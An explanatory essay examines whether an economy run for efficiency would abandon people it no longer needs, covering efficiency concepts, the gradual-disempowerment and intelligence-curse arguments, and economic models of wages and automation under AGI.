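# Whether an economy run for efficiency would abandon people it no longer needs, and whether indifference differs from intent

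## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Most people in a modern economy live on money that others have a reason to pay them. An employer pays a welder because the employer wants welding done and knows of no cheaper way to get it. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked what would happen to people if those reasons disappeared. One view is that an economy run for efficiency would abandon them, even if nobody wished them harm.

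This view includes a prediction that a system rewarding only efficiency would stop supporting people once it could replace what they contribute. It also raises the moral question of whether that would be wrong if nobody intended it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a recent version of the prediction in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed broadly in line with what people want only because none of them could thrive without human participation, and that the incentive to look after people would weaken as machines took over the work. A critic of such scenarios summarises the feared outcome in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) as a drift in which institutions "slowly cease to serve human interests". The prediction rests on the dependence argument, which is that institutions serve people only as far as they rely on them. This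 argument does not depend on AI.

In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues decline to argue about whether present institutions are ethical or just. They can do so because the moral question is separate from the question of whether people would be abandoned. Someone could expect abandonment on a vast scale and regard it as a misfortune that wrongs no one, like a drought, while a person confident that pensions and elections would keep everyone fed could still think it would be a grave wrong to let people go hungry.

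### Four meanings of efficiency

Efficiency, in the broadest sense, means getting the most of some measured thing from given resources. The word means little until a speaker names that thing, so critics of markets ask "efficiency of what?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) discusses this question. Four answers are common in arguments about abandonment.

A plant manager usually uses "efficiency" to mean the lowest cost of production. A bakery that makes the same number of loaves with less flour, fuel and paid labor has become more efficient in this sense.

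Economists often use "efficiency" to mean Pareto efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no possible change would make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. If one child has an apple, another has an orange, and each would prefer the other's fruit, the outcome is inefficient until they swap. The test ignores how much each person holds. Dawn's *A fair world doesn't have to be an inefficient one* gives the example of a world in which one person owns all the output and everybody else starves, which can be Pareto efficient. The test can also give different results for a change and for the situation that results. Dismissing a worker who ends up poorer is not an improvement by Pareto's standard, because the worker is worse off. The situation afterwards may still be Pareto efficient, because reinstating the worker would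 now make somebody else worse off.

Nearly every policy hurts someone, so a test that allowed no losers would approve very little. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a looser test. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kaldor had in mind the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* states the test formally, saying that distribution X is superior to distribution Y if and only if some redistribution of X is Pareto-preferred to Y. Suppose new machinery brings a firm's owners and customers £10 million and costs its former workers £6 million. The change passes even if the workers are never compensated.

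The word "could" sharply separates this test from Pareto's. Wight (2017), in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, complains that most economics textbooks leave out the ethical difference between outcomes that everyone involved accepts as a gain and the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency that governments use in policy. Glick and Lozada, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, discuss Kaldor and Hicks under the heading "the realm of coercion".

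Finally, the measure can be money. For a firm this means profit, so it keeps whichever of two plants has the better margin. For a whole society, the American legal scholar Richard Posner proposed "wealth maximisation", which favours the arrangement that maximises people's total willingness to pay. By that standard, a rich man with a mild cough who would pay £500 for a dose of medicine should get it ahead of a dying man who has only £50. Willingness to pay depends partly on ability to pay, so this standard gives hardly any weight to the needs of people without money.

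Hammond (1982), in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, quotes Posner's concession that, under wealth maximisation, people who cannot earn a minimum living are "entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless somebody with wealth cares about them. Hammond replied that the principle, taken to its conclusion, treats people who have outlived their usefulness like old sheep that no longer give good wool. He also objected that Posner had equated wealth maximisation with the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test. The test uses only aggregates, while a sum of willingness to pay can take account of who holds what. Economists had also known since 1941 that the test can rank each of two options above the other when the change between them is large enough to shift prices.

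The prediction about abandonment mainly concerns cost and profit, because competition rewards firms for lowering one and raising the other. People who defend a market outcome as efficient may instead mean that it meets Pareto's or Kaldor's standard, so the two sides can argue at length without contradicting each other.

In the study of optimisation, an optimiser is any process that searches for the options that score highest on an objective, such as routing software or a purchasing manager comparing bids. The objective is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Quarterly profit may stand in for a company's long-run health, and national income for how well a population lives.

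### Effective demand and being needed

A market responds to wants that people can pay for. Adam Smith, in *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), called such wants "effectual demand" (economists now say "effective demand") and contrasted them with "absolute demand". A very poor man might like to own a coach and six horses, Smith observed, but nobody will ever bring a coach to market to satisfy him, because he cannot pay the rent, wages and profit that go into making one. The distinction also applies to necessities, so a hungry person with no money needs bread but has no effective demand for it.

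Effective demand has to come from wages, property, or transfers. A transfer is income that people receive for some reason other than their work or property, such as a pension or a grant. Someone who loses a job therefore keeps some effective demand as long as their savings last or they receive a transfer.

People are needed, in the sense used here, if they contribute something that others would pay or bargain to keep. The obvious example is labour, but a government may also need people for their taxes or military service, and a bank may need their savings. Someone can be needed in one of these ways but not in another. A retired couple with a large deposit contribute no labour, but their bank would want to keep them as customers. An army may want to recruit an unemployed man of twenty even if no employer wants to hire him.

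A person can be useful without being needed. A typist's work may be as useful as ever, but if software produces the same pages for almost nothing, nobody will pay much to keep the typist. People can also be needed as a group when none of them is needed individually. A mine owner can replace any one miner within a week but may be unable to replace all of them, which gives a strike its force. The prediction about abandonment concerns people who are not needed even as a group.

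Affection is a separate reason for supporting someone. A family may support a grandfather who contributes nothing that anyone would pay for. Posner's exception for people whom somebody wealthy cares about covers this case, but their support then depends on that person continuing to care.

### Degrees of abandonment

Abandonment is the withdrawal of income or support that people have come to depend on. In the mildest cases, a worker loses a wage and finds another within a month or two. In more serious cases, no employer will pay a living wage for the worker's skills, and the household lives on transfer payments. If those payments shrink or stop, the family sells what it owns and relies on relatives. In the most severe cases, people cannot buy the food, heating or medicine they need to stay alive, and nobody provides these things.

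Two writers who agree that an economy "abandons" workers may mean different points on this range. The mild form is common, but evidence for it does little to establish the extreme form.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, a division that does not match this one. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues regard that as an enormous loss. Labour's share of national income tends towards zero in this scenario, so many people would presumably lose wages they had depended on. That is abandonment towards the milder end of the range, because income from shares or transfers replaces the wages. Absolute disempowerment is at or near the far end, because people struggle to meet basic needs inside an outwardly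 wealthy economy.

### One factory closure, told four times

Suppose a woman owns the only large factory in a small town, and it employs 400 people. She closes it, all 400 lose their wages, and many cannot find other work. These facts stay the same in everything that follows.

Intent means aiming at a harm, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. She might close the factory to punish the workers for going on strike the year before, in which case their hardship is her goal. Or she might bear no grudge but own a second plant down the road and want people desperate enough to work there for half the pay, in which case their hardship is a means. A rough test of intent is whether her plan would have failed if all 400 had walked into better jobs the next morning.

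Now suppose that a plant abroad can make the same goods for a third less. She has read the estimates of how many families will suffer and has lost sleep over them, but she goes ahead with the plan. The harm is a foreseen side effect, meaning that she expects it but does not aim at it. If all 400 found better jobs the next morning, she would be relieved, and the plan would work just as well.

Suppose a different owner moves production to the same foreign plant. She has the same estimates, but they make no difference to her. If she could move production in two ways at identical cost, and one spared half the workforce, she would have no preference between them. This is indifference, which means giving no weight to whether others come to harm. It overlaps with the previous case, because an indifferent owner may foresee the harm. "Foreseen side effect" describes how the harm relates to the plan,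 while "indifference" describes how much the harm matters to the planner. The owner who lost sleep gave the workers some weight but decided that the savings mattered more. An owner who never asked for the estimates could also be indifferent, without having foreseen anything.

In the remaining version, the workers are abandoned through neglect, which means failing to protect people whom one could and should protect. The owner had promised severance pay and never set the money aside. Or the fault lies with the town's employment office, which had the funds and the duty to support the workers, but a clerk left their applications in a drawer. Neglect requires no particular state of mind, so the clerk may have been fond of the workers but badly organised. Because the definition includes "should", anyone who calls an abandonment neglect has already answered part of the moral question, whereas calling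 it a "foreseen side effect" leaves that question open.

### Why "the system" is a puzzling subject

The factory has an owner, so we can ask what she wanted, but many closures involve no comparable person. Customers switch to a cheaper brand, a bank declines to renew a loan, a fund sells its shares, and the plant shuts without anyone deciding very much. People then say that the system does not care about the workers, and it is hard to say exactly what they mean.

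The claim is unclear partly because "the system" could mean a market, an economy or capitalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on markets distinguishes markets, where people exchange goods and services, from an economy, which also includes the legal framework, households, corporations and often a state sector. The defining feature of capitalism is private ownership of capital. A pension office is part of the economy but not the market, so whether "the system" would stop supporting people may depend on whether the speaker counts the pension office as part of it. Describing any economy that has a pension office as a system that rewards only efficiency is also a simplification.

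The verbs cause more difficulty. Smith wrote that industry "naturally aims" at supplying the effectual demand and no more, but his explanation shows that the phrase is shorthand. When too much of something reaches the market, landlords withdraw land, labourers withdraw labour and employers withdraw stock, each out of their own interest. Supply falls until it matches demand, though none of them aims at that result.

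Legal theorists face a similar question about whether statutes have a purpose. Some economic analysts of law ascribe a purpose to whoever made a rule and ask whether the rule serves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the economic analysis of law, others refuse to do this because no single person controls what a legislature enacts. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem to argue that combining many people's interests, even on fair terms, may yield no coherent purpose. An economy has far more participants than a legislature, and they never vote on a text.

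"Care" is even harder to apply. LPE Project's *Your Boss Doesn't Care About You*, an essay on motives in markets, defines caring for someone as being moved, for its own sake, by the fact that an option would help meet their needs. People can be provided for without being cared for in this sense, as when Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker supply a customer's dinner out of self-interest.

Without the metaphor, "the economy abandoned them" means that many people, each responding to their own incentives, together withdrew the income others had come to depend on. "The economy does not care" may mean only that the economy has no concern for people, just as the weather has none. It may also be an accusation that the economy disregards people as the indifferent owner did. That accusation assumes that an economy can have attitudes, and philosophers dispute whether markets can.

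## The view that institutions look after people because they need them

The dependence argument rests only on what employers and governments would lose if people stopped contributing, so it does not depend on an economy having attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest version in six claims.

Kulveit and colleagues describe today's economies, states and cultures as "aligned" with human preferences, meaning that these large systems, in which people take part, broadly produce what people want. They add that nothing inherent in these systems keeps them aligned.

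The second claim is that two kinds of human influence have kept institutions aligned until now. People have explicit influence when they vote, choose one product over another or go on strike. They have implicit influence because the system runs on their work and thought. A mine owner who needs healthy miners has a reason to pay for a clinic even if no miner has asked for one, and a minister who wants to rig an election needs officials willing to miscount the votes. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also means that nobody can test the claim directly.

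Explicit influence depends on implicit influence more than the two labels suggest. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the work, and a shopper's choices matter to a firm only while the shopper has money, which for most people comes from wages. Voting depends least on implicit influence.

The third claim is that both kinds of influence would shrink as systems came to rely less on human work and thought, and results might drift from what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, makes the same claim and adds a case in which people keep their jobs. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even while producing work that expresses different values.

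Some systems already reward results that are bad for people, and the fourth claim is that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the example of clickbait in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded in August 2025 and released in January 2026. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait and producers know they are making it, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving every producer a loyal AI assistant would leave that incentive in place.

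The fifth claim is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that make replacement easier, which brings in more profit. The sixth claim is that if several systems drifted this way together, people would end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

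The early claims, that people would lose influence as machines took over their work, are easier to accept than the last one, that they would lose nearly all of it. The case for the extreme outcome therefore depends on how losing some influence might eventually leave people without enough to live on.

### How people could lose the means of life

Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off, could become absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot meet basic needs.

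Machines, or the firms that run them, might outbid people for land and energy. If an acre of data centre earns far more than an acre of wheat, its operator can pay more for the land, and food becomes more expensive for people. Duvenaud expects this to happen late. Goods and services would first get much cheaper, and people might live comfortably for a long time before growth made some basic resource scarce again. A family living on its own acre would then be using land and energy that could run a very large number of digital minds, and others might come to see that as wasteful. The family could lose its land without anyone seizing it. Duvenaud points out that property taxes already push older people out of houses larger than they need.

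Producers could also stop making goods that only people use. Suppose a factory must sell to a million patients to cover the fixed cost of making a medicine. If half of them can no longer pay, the owner may switch the plant to making coolant for computers, leaving the other half without a medicine they can afford. Producers will serve a market only if enough buyers can pay, so people could go without even while they still had some money.

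People might also lose any say in economic decisions, including decisions about property they legally own. Duvenaud compares them to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Human shareholders would be in a similar position in a machine economy hundreds of times larger than today's if they neither ran it nor understood it. Duvenaud doubts that their property rights would hold indefinitely.

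Duvenaud admits to having no decisive argument against people keeping some small rent forever, and grants that supporting them might be very cheap. That is a large concession, because a tiny share of an enormous economy could feed everyone. A prediction of absolute disempowerment needs the further assumption that people could not keep even that share.

### Owners and governments with nothing to gain

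Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar prediction in *The Intelligence Curse*, based on the motives of those in charge. They argue that "powerful actors" (organisations with large resources, such as states and corporations) look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt.

A government funded by taxes gains from good schools, roads and courts because they raise its citizens' incomes. Companies also gain from looking after people they need. Silicon Valley firms offered programmers free meals and laundry because programmers with scarce skills could leave for a competitor.

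The essay's title adapts the "resource curse", economists' name for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect on incentives. Companies would earn money from AI systems and governments would tax those companies, so neither would get a return from spending on ordinary people. Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse had taken hold if taxes on AI companies came to dominate government revenue as oil does in some countries. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But Norway looks after its citizens very well, so this test can show that a government has less incentive to look after people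 without showing that it neglects them.

Drago and Laine also answer the common reply that people will always want human teachers. In their view, the state would have lost its reason to fund schools, and parents without wages could not pay the fees, though they may well still want human teachers.

This account overlaps with that of Kulveit and colleagues, since both involve competition. Drago and Laine think a firm that kept its human staff would lose to rivals that did not, and that a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind other states. The two accounts differ over who benefits. In *The Intelligence Curse*, identifiable owners and officials save money by neglecting people, and people at the top take most of the proceeds, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't depend on anyone benefiting. Managers and ministers who resist the pressure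 to replace people lose their positions to others who give in, and the result may be one that nobody wanted, not even the owners of the machines.

If every chief executive and minister sincerely wished to keep the population in comfort, Drago and Laine's prediction would lose much of its force, though rivalry between states would remain. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction would hardly change, and Duvenaud says that competition would push people aside even in a civilisation where everybody loved humans. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process that requires "no malice". An institution comes to treat human deliberation as slow and costly, and hands more decisions to AI. Its staff then lose the skill to make those decisions, and eventually nobody can challenge the ones the AI makes. Applied to the factory closure, Drago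 and Laine's account involves an owner who is indifferent or puts savings first, while in Kulveit and colleagues' account the plant shuts without anyone deciding very much.

The idea that an economy can make its own workers superfluous is much older than AI. Karl Marx argued in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) that as employers accumulate wealth, they spend a growing share of it on machinery and a shrinking share on wages. This keeps producing a "relative surplus population", meaning more people than employers currently want, though not more than the earth could feed. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises Marx's view that machinery also ultimately lowers the wages of those still in work, by making the goods they live on cheaper. Marx called the surplus workers an industrial reserve army because they were still useful to employers, who could hire them when trade picked up and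 whose existing workers earned less because of the competition for jobs. In the AI versions of the argument, surplus workers lose even this use, since an employer who can copy a program doesn't need a reserve of unemployed people.

### Which needs would lapse

Automation would not end every kind of need at once.

Institutions most plainly need people for their labour, though even that need could fade unevenly. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of core tasks, and a person keeps the job until machines can do all of them. If machines can do 90% of all tasks and a typical job has five core tasks drawn at random, the chance that machines can do all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so people would still fill about 41% of such jobs. If machines can do 99% of tasks, that share falls to about 5%. Average pay in the remaining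 jobs can hold steady or rise while workers' total income collapses, so high pay for the few people still working would be poor evidence that people in general were still needed.

Workers also provide savings, which banks and funds lend to firms that build machines. Rapid automation could therefore undermine itself by shrinking the wages out of which people save. Edhan and Hellman ask when the process could pay for itself, and answer with a simple balance:

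B = S − T

Here S is the saving from income earned by physical capital and "artificial labour" (software and robots that do work people would otherwise do). T is the least investment that would maintain the machinery and carry automation forward. When B is zero or more, automation has achieved "breakaway" and no longer depends on saving from wages.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 40 and save a tenth of it, or 4. The owners of capital and machines receive the other 60 and save half, or 30. If T is 32, then B is −2, and further automation needs 2 of the 4 units that workers save. Some years later, output is still 100, but workers receive 25 and the owners receive 75, of which they save 37.5. If T has risen to 35, B is +2.5, and automation could continue even if the workers saved nothing. The shift of income from workers to machines was enough to make B positive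 without any growth in output. Edhan and Hellman prove that such a shift can sustain breakaway even where additional automation lowers total output.

People could therefore stop being needed for production and for finance at different times, in either order. Machines might do nearly all the work while their expansion still drew on workers' savings, or income from machines might pay for their expansion while many tasks still required a person. If raising money from workers costs more than using internal funds, an investor who expects wages to fall may also begin to do without workers' money while it is still worth having.

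The need for savings still looks like weak protection. Most workers save out of wages, so this source of bargaining power shrinks as their labour loses value. The model classes income by source, so a pensioner's dividends count as income from capital, and breakaway could occur even if ordinary people owned a good part of the machinery. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how close any actual economy is to breakaway.

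Drago and Laine expect that taxes on AI profits could replace the taxes governments collect on wages. It might matter more that governments would no longer need soldiers, because soldiers can refuse orders. Duvenaud observes that someone attempting a coup today has to persuade many commanders and troops, whereas a few people with administrator access could control a robot army. Drago and Laine add that better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove the threat of revolt, which they regard as the main reason some autocrats spend on welfare.

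Businesses also need customers, but this does not guarantee that anyone would give people money to spend. A firm gains nothing by giving people £100 to spend on its products, since it gets its own money back and has parted with the goods. Drago and Laine think that firms might rely on ordinary consumers for a short time and then sell to one another, to states and to the very rich. They suggest that owners who wanted territory, security or a colony on Mars could keep an economy active without a mass market.

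Unlike everything else on this list, votes cannot legally come from machines, so politicians in a democracy would still need people's votes after machines had replaced workers and soldiers.

### Whether people would notice and vote to stop it

Many people respond that voters would see what was happening and elect governments that would stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system people might use as a defence is under pressure from the others. Voters might try to protect their economic position through the state, but companies that gained from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. A government that no longer depended on taxing its citizens' wages would also have less reason to side with them.

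Duvenaud adds that voters may find that nobody can carry out what they vote for. Candidates would promise to protect human jobs, then discover that slowing automation meant falling behind other countries. Duvenaud says that when governments consider a matter vital, they tend not to ask voters, and none of the states that built nuclear weapons held a referendum first. Noticing a danger may not help much either. Many people saw the First World War coming, and their efforts to prevent it contributed to the problem.

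Protest might also become harder. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine rule drove to the capital and parked there for weeks. Duvenaud argues that in an automated economy, people would have no trucks to protest with. People without jobs would have more time for politics, and if a public grant were their only income, they would have good reason to campaign for a larger one. Duvenaud expects governments to find this intolerable and restrict political freedom.

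Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, saw a tension in the claim that the same people would lose their political power and become such effective activists that the state would have to suppress them. Duvenaud accepted both claims, and thought the activism would provoke the crackdown. Wiblin also doubted that international competition would be strong enough to make a British or Canadian government abolish elections while its citizens still had wealth and could organise. Duvenaud agreed that support for democracy would probably decline gradually, and that leaders might coordinate early enough to avoid the worst outcomes.

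The reply therefore shows how voting could fail, but not that it would. Timing matters a great deal because voters who secured firm legal protections while employers and armies still needed people would be in a much stronger position than voters who waited. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) likewise urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse, but they doubt that institutions would stay loyal for long to people with no economic power, so they also want technology that keeps people's work valuable.

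### How its holders put the case in 2026

In the interview released in January 2026, Duvenaud summarized the argument as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." On this view, Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. Duvenaud repeats a story told by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in which Prussia began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because armies of musketeers had become more effective than knights and untrained peasants. The Prussian elite disliked the change but could not risk falling behind. Drago and Laine tell a similar story about metals. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could carry bronze weapons. Cheap iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, and power spread more widely.

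These stories support the claim that rulers treat people better when they come to need them more. But need alone does not ensure good treatment, since plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. Duvenaud's sentence is consistent with this, because it says that need limits how badly rulers will treat people. The example offered is North Korea, whose government still has to feed its farmers and soldiers. The more generous treatment of people in rich democracies also depended on free and educated workers producing more and being able to withhold their work.

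The argument reached a general audience in October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now. The argument's supporters differ in confidence. Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to a summary of the interview by Wiblin, while 80,000 Hours says in its account of the problem that it feels very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. Duvenaud's figure covers the many ways that much of what humanity values could be destroyed, so it is not an estimate of the chance that people would be left without food or shelter.

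## The view that people would still be provided for

Some economists and writers accept that machines may eventually do nearly all the work but still expect people to live well. They argue that people would always have something to sell, that supporting people would cost very little in a much richer economy, and that governments already support many people who do not work. Only the first argument relies on people continuing to earn a living, so the other two matter most if wages collapse.

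### Selling work that a machine does better

People could still be hired for jobs that machines do better, because people already hire others for work they could do better themselves. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) borrows a textbook example of an investor who types faster than any secretary but employs one anyway. Suppose the investor can type a batch of letters in one hour and the secretary needs two. The investor makes $1,000 an hour from deals, while the secretary's next-best job pays $20 an hour. The letters cost $1,000 in lost deals if the investor types them, but only $40 in lost earnings if the secretary does.

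Economists say the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning that the secretary gives up less by typing than the investor does. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, since a person who is worse than others at every task is still less bad at some tasks than at the rest.

Smith applies the idea to AI. An AI system runs on computing power, or "compute", which is limited at any time. Suppose one unit of compute can produce either $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour's appointment or $2,000 worth of engineering. A human doctor produces $200 worth of care in the same hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but each appointment it takes produces $1,000 less than engineering would, so it makes sense to leave the patients to the doctor.

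Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but does not guarantee that the job pays well. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks, at a fraction of today's wages.

Pay has a ceiling because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. In Smith's example, a fifth of a unit of compute could replace the doctor's $200 worth of care. While a unit is worth $2,000 to engineers, that fifth costs $400 and the doctor's job is safe. If compute became plentiful and its price fell to $500 a unit, that fifth would cost $100, and the doctor could charge no more than that for the same care.

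The ceiling on wages can also fall below the cost of staying alive. Suppose a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $1, and a day's necessities cost $20. Ten hours of work then buys only half a day's necessities. Even with a comparative advantage and a full-time job, this person would starve without other income. If machines also brought the price of necessities down to $10, ten hours' pay would cover them. The outcome depends on whether the cost of living falls as fast as the cost of the machine.

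Smith argues that compute would not become very cheap. More AI would make society richer, a richer society would want more from AI, and the most valuable uses would keep bidding up the price of compute. Rich customers might then willingly pay a person $300 for a haircut. Smith is right that abundance would not eliminate comparative advantage. But wages depend on the price of compute, and it is less clear that this price would keep rising.

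### Wages when computers can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages in such an economy. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the know-how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Some work might take an enormous amount of compute. For example, patients may value a human therapist's warmth, but Restrepo assumes that a sufficiently powerful system, available at any hour and never tired, could make up for lacking that warmth.

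The model divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work is work that the economy must do more of to keep growing, such as producing energy and food. "Supplementary" work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, and Restrepo's possible examples include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If they left all the farming to people, the supply of other goods would keep growing while the supply of food stayed the same, and food would become so valuable that farming by machine would be profitable. This is consistent with comparative advantage. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods, and its costs then set the relative price of the two.

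In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to reproduce everything workers do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Each worker's wage equals the value of the compute it would take to do that worker's job, so total wages are A × H and labour's share of output is H/(Q + H).

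Suppose A is 1 and H is 100. When Q is also 100, output is 200 and workers receive 100, or half. When Q reaches 900, output is 1,000 and workers still receive 100, or a tenth. When Q reaches 9,900, output is 10,000 and their share is 1%, even though their pay is still 100.

The ceiling on pay also applies to supplementary work. People may keep these jobs permanently, but only because so many people do them that pay stays too low to make automation worthwhile.

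Restrepo's figures suggest that labour's share could fall to almost nothing. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10²⁸, while the world's computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Current capacity is far below that limit, at 10²¹ by Restrepo's estimate, which is equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. However, a program might need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

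More hopefully, total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. If one worker in every hundred moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old methods, together they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they earned outside, their move would raise the economy's total output, which is impossible if competition has already put every resource to its most productive use. So they must earn at least that much outside.

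This proof treats labour and compute as the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to bid against the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that even if it did not, wages and rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But land ownership is unequal. A tenant's wages could fall below the price of food while landlords gained more than the tenant lost. That change would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the landlords could compensate the tenant, not that they do, so the tenant might still go hungry.

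Smith also regards competition for land and energy as the main danger. When reposting the essay in 2026, Smith explained that its conclusion depends on a limit that constrains AI but not people, and proposed laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need. The cost of making chips may already be such a limit. By one rule of thumb, the price of a chip factory doubles every four years, so cheap energy alone would not produce unlimited compute.

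Even if total wages hold up, some workers could lose badly. Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually when compute is scarce, and workers to move to other tasks. But if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better software, a new program can take over a task suddenly. Workers who earn a premium because only they can do an essential task lose that premium as soon as software can do it too.

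In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and better technology raises the output from each unit of compute. Restrepo's equations then imply that wages rise with technology, which gives some support to Smith's expectation of rising pay. But output rises faster than wages because the amount of compute also grows, so labour's share of output again tends to zero.

Restrepo's title refers to a loss of meaning. Work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy their absence would hardly affect living standards. The model also implies that workers would lose bargaining power. In the numerical example above, once Q reaches 9,900, a strike by every worker would reduce output by 1%, so employers could easily do without all of them, even though they would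 still pay each one something.

### Why people are not horses

Economists have compared workers who are no longer needed with horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role as the most important factor in production would shrink, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

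*Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* reproduces a passage from *A Farewell to Alms* by the economic historian Gregory Clark. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had already taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled wagons and worked in the mines. After the internal combustion engine arrived, their number fell to below two million by 1924. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed, just as $10 a day is too low for the worker who needs $20.

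Smith disagrees about which cost mattered. Feed became cheaper over the period, and the main expenses were city land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals. On either account, a horse cost more to keep than it earned.

The comparison between people and horses fails once the horses are no longer needed, because an owner could decide to stop keeping a horse. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, wrote that people "are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. In a 1983 newsletter article that *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes, he pointed out that a farmer could not put off buying a tractor by feeding the horses less. The farmer got rid of them, and this caused no political trouble because horses cannot vote.

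People can also own the machines that replace them. Leontief gave the example of a prosperous Iowa farm. In the 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and most of its income was in effect wages. By 1982 it worked far fewer hours, and at the going wage its labour might have been worth less than before. The family was still much better off, because it owned expensive machinery and received the income from it.

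But that family was lucky. According to *Automation and Job Loss*, farming employed 25–30% of American workers in the 1930s and only 2–3% by 1982, so roughly nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left farming. They found other work, but people in a fully automated economy might not be able to. Someone with neither a farm nor a job would have only the vote to rely on. Leontief warned that if machines suddenly provided everything, "everyone would starve in Paradise" until governments found new ways of distributing income.

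Leontief was wrong about timing. American unemployment was above 10% when his warning appeared in September 1982, and he expected it to keep rising from one business cycle to the next. Unemployment later fell to 5.5% or below in several periods. The failed forecast is a good reason to distrust predictions that mass unemployment is about to arrive, but it is not evidence about how people without work or property would fare if it did.

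### When support becomes cheap

Low wages need not mean poverty if people have another source of income. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guessed that there was about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years. Even then, Barnett wrote, dividends, welfare payments and charity could keep people comfortable.

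Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output a year, so the average income is one unit. Machines then raise output to 1,000 units while the population stays the same. Even if nobody earned wages, everyone could receive the old average income from 100 units, a tenth of the new output. Giving everyone half the old average would take a twentieth.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate of what full automation would bring. They calculate that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. All three work on automating labour, and their essay ends with an invitation to join their company.

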